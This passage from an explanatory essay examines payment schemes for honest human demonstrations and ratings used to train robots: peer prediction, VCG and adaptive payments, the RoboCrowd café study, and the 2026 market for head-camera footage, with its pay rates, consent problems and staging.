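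score = ln(actual share who gave it / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it. The table applies the formula to a large group whose clip ratings have the same percentages as before.

| Clip | Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Good" | 85% | 68.2% | +0.22 |
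| | "Poor" | 15% | 31.0% | −0.73 |
| Poor | "Good" | 45% | 60.9% | −0.30 |
| | "Poor" | 55% | 37.5% | +0.38 |

A rater who thinks a clip is poor should put the probability that it really is poor at 79 per cent. Saying "poor" then earns 0.15 on average and saying "good" loses 0.19, so the rater does better by being honest, even though this rater expects most people to say "good". This is because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do, so their own answer is likely to turn out more common than the average prediction.

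The truth serum suits questions of taste because it doesn't need a correct answer. A collector could use it to ask commuters whether they would accept five extra minutes for a quieter road. But as Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, its guarantee requires very many people to answer each question, which is too expensive for thousands of clips. They add that in a later version for small groups, people can earn the most by all giving the same answer, whatever they saw.

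### Comparing answers across many clips

Suppose two reviewers judge whether clips show a success. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and half the clips are successes. Honest reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 per cent of the time. If each earns 1 for agreement and loses 1 for disagreement, an honest reviewer averages 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 per clip.

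*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figures for two people labelling photographs of cats and tigers. If looking at a photograph takes effort worth 0.1 and the other person is honest, honest work nets 0.54, a random label earns 0, and looking and then lying loses 0.74. But if both people always give the same label without looking, each earns 1.

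Dasgupta and Ghosh remove this temptation by also comparing reports on two unrelated clips, one that only the first reviewer judged and one that only the second judged. The reviewers earn 1 if they agree on their shared clip and lose 1 if their reports on the unrelated clips match. Their average payment is how often they agree on shared clips minus how often they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes.

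| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same clip | Agreement on unrelated clips | Paying 1 or −1 for agreement alone | Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss separate coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they see | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Say yes whenever a clip is short, if half are | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

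Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even when reviewers differ in skill and the collector doesn't know how skilled each one is.

If everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, they are paid as much as if they were honest, because reversing every answer leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. Han and colleagues note that no scheme without prior knowledge can rule out this kind of relabelling. A few trusted reviewers can fix the problem. If each clip has any chance, however small, of being judged by an honest reviewer who is right more than half the time, the honest equilibrium becomes essentially the only one.

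The last row of the table is more troubling: two reviewers who both judge by a clip's length earn more than honest ones, and they could settle on this shortcut without talking to each other. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that people who make no effort learn nothing about the task. In practice, a reviewer can see a clip's length without watching it.

The incentive also weakens when most clips are successes. For reviewers who are right with probability p, when a share s of clips are successes, the average honest payment is

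2 × (2p − 1)² × s × (1 − s)

(The formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof leaves out the 2, although their definition of the payment implies it.) If 95 per cent of clips are successes, the payment falls from 0.32 to 0.06, so the collector must pay about five times as much per point to give the same incentive.

Reviewers may care about more than the average payment. With one shared clip and one unrelated pair, honest reviewers score −1 about 9 per cent of the time, while two reviewers who say yes to everything always score 0. Reviewers who could lose their jobs over a negative score may therefore prefer to say yes every time. Han and colleagues credit *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) with a scheme that keeps honesty optimal even when the value people place on a score is not proportional to its size.

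A collector can also combine peer comparisons with a few checks. Suppose checks show that one reviewer, Ana, is right 90 per cent of the time. Another reviewer, Ben, agrees with her on 74 per cent of clips. If b is Ben's accuracy, then 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.74, so b is 0.8. The collector can pay Ben for his accuracy without checking his work. But the calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. If the same blurred clips mislead both reviewers, Ben will look more accurate than he is.

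### When the report is a whole trajectory

Whether a clip shows a success has one correct answer, but there are many good ways to drive across town. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) points out that most quality controls for crowd work assume one correct answer per question, although even experts disagree on typical tasks such as judging whether a search result is relevant.

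Exact matches between trajectories are also rare, so the collector has to decide how similar two of them must be to count as agreement. Suppose Lena, Joan and Tariq demonstrate driving styles of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The collector compares each of them with one of the other two, chosen at random, and pays $1 if the styles are close enough. With a threshold of 0.1, nobody earns anything, and with a threshold of 0.4, everyone always earns the dollar. With a threshold of 0.2, Joan always earns it, while Lena and Tariq earn it half the time. Lena and Tariq could each double their expected pay by driving like Joan. If both did, the collector would wrongly conclude that all three prefer a style of 0.4.

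Subtracting the agreement on unrelated trips, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, removes the reward for conformity but doesn't reward sincerity. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers always choose the quieter road and 30 per cent always choose the faster one. A driver who likes quiet agrees with a random partner on 70 per cent of shared trips and 70 per cent of unrelated ones, and so earns nothing on average. The same is true of a driver who likes speed and of one who picks roads at random. The payment rewards only what varies from trip to trip, such as noticing that roadworks have closed a street, so drivers have a reason to observe the roads but no reason to reveal their tastes.

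Nobody seems to have published a payment scheme that provably makes honest demonstration the best choice when the report is a whole trajectory. The closest is a method from *Peer Neighborhood Mechanisms*, which Richardson and Faltings (2023) designed for reports that don't fall into a few categories. It replaces exact matches with matches inside a *neighbourhood* of similar reports, and forms the neighbourhoods by dividing the possible reports in several ways. They prove that one version can have honest equilibria.

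That version could suit trajectories that record what a person observed. But demonstrators create their trajectories, and sincere trajectories differ because people want different things. Someone also has to choose the neighbourhoods. If the neighbourhoods depend only on travel time, drivers can match each other perfectly while hiding how they feel about noise.

Collusion is also easier. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each person's partner at random after all the reports are in, so that two people can't arrange to match. But a large group of demonstrators can still agree in an online forum to use the same easy route, and each of them will then match almost any partner.

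Collectors have tended to define quality in other ways. *RoboCrowd* (2024), a study of crowdsourced robot demonstrations, treats the collector as a principal and the demonstrators as agents. It calls an incentive *aligned* if its effect on the demonstrators' actions makes both sides better off. The researchers measure this by the number and length of demonstrations, quality scores from human judges, and the performance of the trained policies. These measures can show whether a demonstration is useful, but not whether it reflects what the demonstrator wants.

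Peer comparison is more practical when some people record the trajectories and others answer narrow questions about them, such as whether the robot touched the glass. Miller and colleagues recommend dividing complex ratings into narrower ones, for example by rating a restaurant's food, decor and service separately. They also show that a scheme can reward people for picking the right category on a coarse scale, but their proof covers only products that come in two types. Even if such a scheme works perfectly, it ensures only that people judge the trajectories honestly, not that the demonstrators record them honestly.

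### Charging people for their effect on others

Paying for care doesn't stop Tariq from exaggerating, because his motive is to get a brisker taxi. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism counters this motive by charging people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe it as the general way to make honesty optimal while maximising the group's total benefit in auctions of several items. Its simplest version is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule the mechanism out, because these people also care about money.

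The household robot that can either clean or cook shows how the mechanism would work with reward functions. The values are now in dollars.

| | Cleaning | Cooking | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joan | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tariq | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The robot cooks because cooking has the higher total. Without Joan, it would have cleaned, because cleaning is worth 1.5 to Lena and Tariq and cooking is worth only 1.2. Joan therefore pays the difference of 0.3. Neither Lena nor Tariq changes the result, so neither pays.

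When the robot followed the median, Lena gained 0.1 by claiming that cleaning was worth 1.0 to her. The same claim would still make the robot clean, but Lena would now pay 0.4, the difference between what cooking and cleaning are worth to Joan and Tariq (1.6 and 1.2), so she does better by telling the truth.

To use this mechanism with IRL, the collector would infer a reward function from each person's trajectories and enter its values in the table. Those values would have to be in money, but the commuter's trips show only that a unit of noise is worth five minutes. Choices that involve a price could be used to convert minutes to money. If the commuter is indifferent between a $1 toll and five extra minutes, a unit of noise is also worth $1.

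The incentive to be honest would also change slightly, because people do best under the VCG mechanism if the learner infers their true reward function. If IRL would infer the wrong one from someone's natural driving, that person has a reason to drive unnaturally until it infers the right one. This resembles the helpful teaching in the office-supplies game, but a collector who assumes people are driving normally would have to allow for it.

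The mechanism doesn't motivate a hired operator who doesn't care what the machine does. It is also open to collusion. If Lena and Tariq both claim that cleaning is worth 1.5 to them, the robot cleans. Neither pays anything, because the robot would still have cleaned if either report alone were removed. Lena gains 0.1 and Tariq gains 0.2, while Joan's benefit, which was 0.6 after her charge, falls to 0.3.

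### Payments that adjust over time

A payment that only just covers the cost of effort can fail if the collector has misjudged people's skill. For the cat and tiger photographs, Han and colleagues calculate that the cheapest suitable payment is 5/32 for agreement and −5/32 for disagreement. Labellers who are right 90 per cent of the time then earn 0.1 on average, exactly the cost of looking. If they are right only 80 per cent of the time, they earn 0.056, less than looking costs them. Payments of 1 and −1 still work for labellers who are right only about 66 per cent of the time, but they give those who are right 90 per cent of the time an average of 0.64 for work that costs 0.1.

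Han and colleagues propose a scheme that starts with generous payments and reduces them as the collector learns more:

1. For a limited period, the collector obtains the true answers from an outside source and pays people for matching them.
2. From these reports, the collector estimates how one person's answers relate to another's.
3. The collector calculates peer payments that keep honesty optimal for every pattern within the margin of error.
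4. The collector repeats the estimate and the calculation at longer and longer intervals, and lowers the payments as the margin of error shrinks.

With high probability, honesty stays optimal throughout. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total overpayment grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds doubles the total and halves the average per round. Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive scheme can improve on this rate in the worst case.

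The proof assumes that people care only about their pay in the current round. That is a strong assumption, because the scheme uses what people reveal early on to cut their later pay. Workers who understood this might hold back at first, as in the ratchet effect.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, do without true answers altogether. They infer the most likely answers from everyone's labels together, then score each label by the probability that it is right. The payment is

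a × (score − 0.5) + b

where b is a fixed base rate and a sets how strongly pay depends on accuracy. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a by observing how estimated accuracy responds. If careful labellers average a score of 0.9 and random ones 0.5, care raises pay by 0.4a, so effort worth $0.50 requires a to be above $1.25.

Standard methods of inferring answers tended to overestimate accuracy when the labels were bad, which would have led the algorithm to reward poor work. Hu and colleagues developed a less biased method, and their scheme performed consistently well with simulated workers, including some who learned from experience instead of calculating their best strategy. But their proof that the accuracy estimates converge requires most workers to report truthfully, so a collector who begins with a mostly careless crowd can't rely on the proof.

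### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

In the first experimental test of peer prediction, people paid under the mechanism reported less truthfully than people who had no incentive to be truthful. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes the experiment, in which Gao and colleagues (2014) had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, play a simple reporting game many times. The researchers explained the general idea and showed players what each of the four possible outcomes would pay. The payments encouraged players to coordinate on untruthful answers, and repeated play, which was not part of the mechanism's original design, probably made that easier.

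The review also covers a 2020 study of long-term forecasts in which one treatment combined payments for accuracy with an extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. Among participants from Mechanical Turk, the average forecast in every group was worse than a random guess, so the study provides little evidence about whether the payments work.

Weaver and Prelec had better results with the truth serum. They mainly used questionnaires that asked people which items, such as brand names, they recognised. Some of the items were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. This is good evidence that the scheme can reduce false claims, although recognising a name is much simpler than demonstrating how to drive.

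People may also not understand or trust a complicated payment. Miller and colleagues anticipated that honest raters would sometimes lose money by chance and might blame their honesty. They cite a 1989 experiment in which training and feedback taught people that honest forecasts paid best under a proper scoring rule.

Explaining the payments can also backfire. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a rule that pays people in chances of winning a fixed prize, which should make honesty the best strategy however they feel about risk. People given detailed information about the incentives reported their beliefs less truthfully, and their false reports tended to be closer to 50 per cent than the truth was.

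A calculation shows why such reports are tempting. Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and someone who reports a probability of x wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't.

| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 40% | 64% | 84% | 80% |

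The false report reduces the overall chance of winning by only four percentage points and nearly doubles the chance in the unlucky case. Someone who sees these figures may reasonably accept the slightly lower overall chance as protection against the unlucky case. A collector could keep the formula private and just tell people that honesty gives them the best overall chance of winning, but people would have to take that on trust.

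Weaver and Prelec's invented items suggest a simpler safeguard, a spot check that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A collector of robot demonstrations could occasionally ask operators to pick up an object that isn't there and mark the task as done or impossible. Operators who mark it as done are either careless or lying, whatever their style.

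## What do collectors pay for, and what do they get?

*RoboCrowd*, a Stanford University study, paid its demonstrators no money. The researchers put a robot in a university café for two weeks and offered passers-by sweets, interesting tasks and a place on a leaderboard. They then labelled the recordings by hand, moment by moment, which makes it possible to see what each incentive produced. Companies that buy recordings on a far larger scale mostly pay by the hour, and they publish much less about what they receive.

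### Sweets, challenges and a leaderboard

The robot's two arms copy the movements of a second pair that the user holds. Users signed in with a university card, completed a consent form and learned the controls in a tutorial that took less than a minute. A tablet then offered them two tasks. Over the two weeks, 231 people made 817 recordings.

The researchers changed the pair of tasks twice in order to test different motives.

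| Days | Recordings | First task | Second task | Time on the second task relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | Pick up a Tootsie Roll | Pick up a Hi-Chew | 2 times |
| 2–5 | 381 | Pick up a Hershey's Kiss | Take a cup from a dispenser and fill it with jelly beans | 1.5 times |
| 6–11 | 307 | Pick up a Hi-Chew from a bin | Open a zip bag, take out a Hi-Chew and close the bag | 4.2 times |

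On the first day, the tasks were about equally difficult but the sweets differed. Users spent twice as long going after Hi-Chews as Tootsie Rolls, and 81 per cent of the 16 people in a separate survey preferred Hi-Chews. In the last pair, only the difficulty differed, yet users spent four times as long on the bag. Users spent more time on the jelly beans than on the chocolate, even though 62 per cent of the people surveyed preferred the chocolate.

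These ratios compare time spent, not the number of attempts, and hard tasks take longer. In the researchers' sample recording, an expert picks up a Hershey's Kiss in about nine seconds, while the bag task has seven stages. Someone who tried the bin and the bag once each would spend most of the time on the bag even with no preference for it, so the fourfold difference overstates the appeal of a challenge. The comparison between sweets avoids this problem, but it comes from a single day.

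Users spent 54 per cent of the recorded time on the set tasks, 10 per cent on the tutorial and 36 per cent on free play, such as trying to unwrap a sweet with the robot's grippers. On the first day, when both tasks were easy, free play took up half the time. The researchers left free play out when they trained the robot. It would be an unusual problem for IRL, because these users were neither making mistakes nor hiding anything. An accurate learner would infer that they wanted to have fun with a robot, but the collector wanted to know how to pick up sweets.

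The leaderboard gave 10 points for an easy task and 20 for a difficult one. People who looked at it supplied significantly more demonstrations than those who didn't, and their demonstrations were better on average. But people chose whether to look. Someone who enjoys the robot plays for longer, improves with practice and has more chances to check the scores, so the same pattern could appear even if the leaderboard had no effect. To find out whether it did, the researchers would have had to show it to a random half of the users.

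Points also depended on users' own reports of whether each attempt had succeeded, which they entered on the tablet. A false claim earned as many points as a real success. The sweets were a better safeguard because users could get one only by steering the robot to it. But the task called for exactly one sweet, and users who grabbed a handful got more sweets than users who followed the instructions. Some users did pick up several at once, deliberately or by accident, and some of the policies trained on their recordings later did the same.

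### What counted as good

The researchers scored task behaviour from 1 to 3, mainly by how smooth it was and how often the user had to retry. A recording also got the lowest score if the user did the task very differently from the experts, for instance by using the opposite arm. A competent person with an unusual method could therefore score badly, as with the automatic filters for robot demonstrations.

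Two easily collected signals gave some indication of quality. People who did the tutorial smoothly tended to do the tasks better afterwards. After each recording, users also rated whether the controls were intuitive and whether the robot had done what they wanted. Those who gave low ratings had lower quality scores on average, but the scores of those who gave high ratings ranged from very poor to very good. A collector could therefore infer little from a high rating, which is a bad sign for methods such as Kim and colleagues' that need people to declare how well they perform.

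### Mixing crowd and expert data

To test whether the crowd's recordings were useful, the researchers collected 30 to 100 expert demonstrations of each task and trained policies in three ways: on expert data alone, on a mixture of expert and crowd data throughout, and on the mixture first, then expert data alone.

| Task | Expert data only | Mixed throughout | Mixed, then expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
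| Hi-Chew (day 1) | 37.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Tootsie Roll | 42.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Hershey's Kiss | 20.0 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Hi-Chew from the bin (days 6–11) | 20.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| Jelly beans | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Hi-Chew from the bag | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

The first four rows give the percentage of successful attempts. No policy completed either of the last two tasks, so those rows give the average percentage of stages completed. Mixing throughout worsened results on four of the six tasks, and finishing on expert data improved results on four.

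These policies copy actions, so they tend to do each thing about as often as it occurs in the data. Suppose a data set has 30 expert demonstrations and 70 from the crowd, and a quarter of the crowd grabbed two sweets. A policy that copies the mixture will grab two sweets about 17 or 18 times in 100. Further training on the experts alone lowers that rate, and the policy can keep what it has learned about moving the arms and finding the sweets, as well as good habits that the experts never demonstrated. The researchers saw trained policies try again after a failed grip, which they had learned from the crowd's failed attempts.

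The crowd's data did not help with the jelly bean task, perhaps because people did it in especially varied ways. Even simple mixing helped with the Hershey's Kiss task. The researchers suggest that more of the recordings for that task were good, and that it benefits from variety because either arm can do it.

Each figure comes from 40 trials, so the small differences mean little. An improvement from 37.5 to 42.5 per cent, for example, is 17 successes instead of 15. The largest gain, from 20 to 40 per cent, is 16 successes instead of 8, only slightly more than chance would often produce. In another test, the researchers trained a policy on the crowd's attempts at the bag and then on 50 expert demonstrations with a different bag, which held tools. This policy slid the bag open 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a policy trained only on the expert demonstrations.

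The same method would achieve nothing in ordinary maximum entropy IRL. If the experts' data determine a single best set of weights, fitting the model to those data gives the same weights wherever the calculation starts, so the crowd's data would make no difference. A neural network reward function might retain something from the crowd's data, but the collector would then also have to worry about which of the crowd's habits it had retained.

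### Cameras on heads

In 2026 many collectors began recording people without using a robot. A worker wears a small head-mounted camera while sewing, cooking or packing boxes, and the collector sells the video or trains on it. The industry calls this *egocentric* data. Lightwheel, one supplier, has released 100,000 hours of it to the public. Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, gives low cost as one reason egocentric data is appealing.

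The Chinese retailer JD.com has published one of the largest plans. The news outlet Rest of World reported in June that the company aims to gather 10 million hours over two years with 100,000 of its employees and 500,000 other people. That is about 17 hours per person. Yi (易, 2026) gives the same totals in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (roughly, "For 10 yuan an hour, she sold herself to robots").

In the United States, the robot maker Figure runs an app called Index that pays people to film everyday tasks. Figure's *Introducing Index* reported 16 million uploaded videos and $15 million in payments at launch, or about 94 cents per video. It also reported that users upload 30 minutes of video per second, which is 43,200 hours a day. With 44,000 people active each week, that is about seven hours per person per week, so the company's figures are at least consistent with one another. Yi reports Figure's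 founder as saying that the number of videos had reached 37.5 million by October.

A smaller company, Memories.ai, told Shao (*In the Race for Robot Training Data*, 2026) that people had recorded more than a million hours in the first month of its trial service. All these totals come from the companies themselves and count what people recorded or uploaded, so the amount useful for training could be much smaller.

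### What an hour is worth

Terms vary widely. At a Chinese clothing factory that Yi describes, workers get an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) an hour for wearing a camera while they sew. Rest of World interviewed a woman in Shandong province, in eastern China, who films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. The Free Press describes Shift, a cleaning service run by the German company MicroAGI. Its cleaners earn around $30 an hour, and customers get the cleaning for free in exchange for letting the company record the whole visit.

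Mifeng, a company that grew out of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, pays only for footage that passes its review. Staff at a launch event in August told reporters that people could earn 45 yuan an hour. When Yi tried the service in October, the basic rate was 20 yuan per accepted hour, with a bonus of 0, 20, 23 or 25 yuan depending on how much accepted footage a person supplied that day. Yi spent half an hour on chores such as wiping tables, of which the reviewers accepted a little over 20 minutes, and earned less than 10 yuan.

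People also have to rent the camera, for 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise. At the basic rate, it takes about two accepted hours a day to cover the full rent. If reviewers accept 80 per cent of what someone records, three hours of recording earn 48 yuan, which leaves 9 after the full rent, or 3 yuan an hour. Eight hours earn 128 yuan, which leaves 89, or about 11 yuan an hour. The bonus would widen this gap. The rent and the bonus encourage people to record for long days, whether or not the later hours show anything new.

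The table sets out what each arrangement rewards.

| Arrangement | What earns more | What earns nothing extra |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus for wearing a camera at work | More hours with the camera on | Showing the work clearly or doing it well |
| An hourly wage for filming chores | Making the chores last | Doing chores that need doing |
| Pay per accepted hour | Passing the review, and more hours per day | Anything the reviewers don't check |
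| A sweet for each completed task | Reaching the sweets, or taking several | Moving smoothly |

The factory bonus distorts behaviour least. The worker would be at the sewing machine anyway, and sewing slowly doesn't increase the bonus unless it lengthens the working day. The employer wants the garments finished, so the worker has a stake in the result. An hourly wage for filming at home is more like the fee per recorded minute that made the commuter seem to care less about time.

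The woman in Shandong told Rest of World that her flat is now spotless because she cleans it repeatedly every day. A policy can still learn from her how to hold a cloth. IRL would struggle to infer her reward, because wiping a clean table takes time and removes no dirt. If minutes and dirt are the only features, IRL can explain her behaviour only by assigning a positive reward to spending time. The video doesn't show that she is paid 20 yuan an hour to do it.

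### Accepted by whom?

A recording may have to pass more than one review. Yi points out that the hours a person records, the hours the platform accepts and the hours its client accepts are three different totals. If these are 100, 80 and 60, the platform pays people for 80 hours but earns money on only 60. At Mifeng's rates, it would lose 400 to 900 yuan in pay on the 20 hours the client rejects, plus the cost of processing them. The people who recorded those hours have met the terms, so they have no reason to prevent the loss.

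Processing footage may cost far more than recording it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed industry expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 to prepare for training. Yi found that footage recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. If both figures describe the same product, vendors are losing money on every sale. The expert probably meant footage that a vendor prepares for one customer, which is also hard to resell. Either way, the person wearing the camera receives a small share of what the finished data cost.

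None of these terms ties pay directly to how useful the footage is. Doing so would be difficult because a recording's value depends on what the collector already has. Memories.ai's chief executive told Shao that two people making coffee in different kitchens supply useful variety. The roboticist Zhongyu Li told Yi that playing one video 100,000 times produces many hours of footage but hardly any information.

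A collector could pay more for recordings of tasks and places that are missing from its data. If people responded by filming themselves in more places, the data would lose little accuracy. But if the collector paid more for unusual ways of doing a task, people would have a reason to do ordinary chores oddly, and a learner would infer preferences they don't have.

### What people knew when they recorded

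The café users had a consent form to read, and a university ethics board had approved the study. Some factory workers have had no explanation. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. Her employer had told her to wear a camera on three occasions. She didn't know the footage would train robots until NPR's reporter told her. NPR found that some workers sign up for the hourly pay, but many others appear to record themselves because their employer tells them to.

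At the clothing factory in Yi's article, managers told workers to wear the camera, work as normal and collect the extra 10 yuan. The workers didn't know where the videos went, and many didn't mind. A data supplier in Dongguan, China, told Rest of World that he tries to win over factory owners by saying the trained robots will one day work in their factories.

People who download an app to record at home are more likely to have chosen the work. So are people who answer job advertisements. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) describes advertisements that recruit stay-at-home mothers and factory workers to collect data at company training facilities or other designated workplaces. But the person with the camera can't consent for everyone in view. Shao notes that recordings can capture colleagues and passers-by. A cleaner at Shift assured the Free Press's reporter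 that the company would blur the reporter's face.

Collectors benefit when workers don't know that a recording will train a robot, because those workers have no reason to protect their jobs by working slowly, as workers do under the ratchet effect. Kirubakaran has done this work for ten years, earns $90 a month and says it is the only job she knows, so she could have a strong reason to hold back if she were told. But the secrecy takes away her chance to refuse, and it doesn't last. In April a video of Indian textile workers wearing head cameras spread widely, and news channels told viewers that the workers were training their own replacements.

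An unexplained camera can also change how people work. A packer who doesn't know what the camera is for may suspect that her employer is checking on her, and may work faster or follow the rules more closely, much as drivers took more care while an insurer monitored them. Recording could also slow people down, and some Chinese factory owners are reluctant to take part because they worry it would. None of these reports compares the same people with and without a camera, so they don't show which effect is larger.

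The threat to jobs may also be less immediate than headlines suggest. A critic of the industry and the head of Objectways, a Karur company that sells such recordings, both told NPR that robots would cost more than human workers in India. Workers who believe this have less reason to hold back when they record.

### Staging, repetition and fraud

Paying for footage that passes a review gives people a reason to find out what the review misses. Figure has acknowledged this problem. Software first screens uploads to Index for technical and visual quality and for whether the content makes sense. Human analysts then check samples of each user's uploads for deliberate attempts to get past the software. Finally, the software compares each stretch of video with footage Figure has already accepted, and discards it if it is too similar.

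That Figure pays analysts to look for evasion is evidence that it happens, but the company doesn't say how many attempts they find or what people do. It doesn't mention machine-generated video either. Comparing videos for similarity should catch someone who uploads the same clip twice, but it would be less effective against someone who folds the same towels in a different room. A convincing generated video might also pass, because it doesn't resemble anything in the collection.

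Sellers have begun to advertise their recordings as unstaged. Humaid promises "Nothing staged, nothing re-shot" in *EgoViz-120*, which contains 120 hours of people mopping corridors, preparing food and doing laundry as part of their jobs. Each clip records one continuous activity with several cameras and motion sensors that share a clock. Faking or editing all of those signals consistently should be harder than faking a single video, but workers could still perform for the cameras.

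Clients sometimes knowingly order staged recordings, so staging isn't always dishonest. At Objectways, NPR watched a woman chop onions in a fake kitchen on a floor fitted out as a three-bedroom house. Elsewhere in the building, a man held robot-like claws and used them to screw lids on and off bottles, an exercise the company repeats about 100 times. Recordings of him can teach a robot to turn a lid, but they contain very little information about what he wants, because he has no use for an open bottle and would stop if the company told him to.

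### Mostly for policies, seldom for rewards

Most of this footage trains policies directly. Figure feeds it into the AI system that controls its robots. Nvidia trained GR00T 2, a model it released in November, on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video and on demonstrations by people operating robots and hand-held grippers. Yi reports that in a test of 72 tasks, robots completed an average of 50 per cent of each task when the model had trained without the first-person video, and 70 per cent when it had trained on all of it. Shi, Peng and colleagues, in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, trained a walking robot on human recordings and a limited amount of robot data. They first adjusted the camera's viewpoint and converted human movements into ones the robot could make. The project's page, *EgoHumanoid*, reports a 51 per cent improvement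 over robot data alone.

Only some work uses such video to learn a reward. Verghese and Atkeson, for example, scored a robot by how objects move in videos of household tasks. One obstacle is that the camera misses things that matter to the person. Yi gives the example of a seamstress who feels whether the cloth is lined up and adjusts her grip. The video shows her hands but not how hard they press.

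The setting can mislead a learner as well. An Objectways employee told NPR that a robot trained on the steel plates common in India might grip an American ceramic plate hard enough to break it, which is partly why the company pays Americans to film their own housework. Someone who handles steel plates roughly may dislike breakages as much as anyone, because rough handling won't break steel. A learner that assumed the plates were ceramic would infer that the person doesn't care whether they break.

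Cleaning can make even honest recordings less useful for IRL. Figure discards near-duplicates and then rebalances the rest so that common activities don't crowd out rare ones. This makes sense for a policy that has to work in many kitchens, but maximum entropy IRL infers the strength of a preference from how often people make the same choice. If a collector kept only one of the commuter's 80 morning trips on the main road and one of the 20 on the canal road, treating the rest as duplicates, the odds would be even and the inferred weight on a minute would fall from 0.277 to zero.
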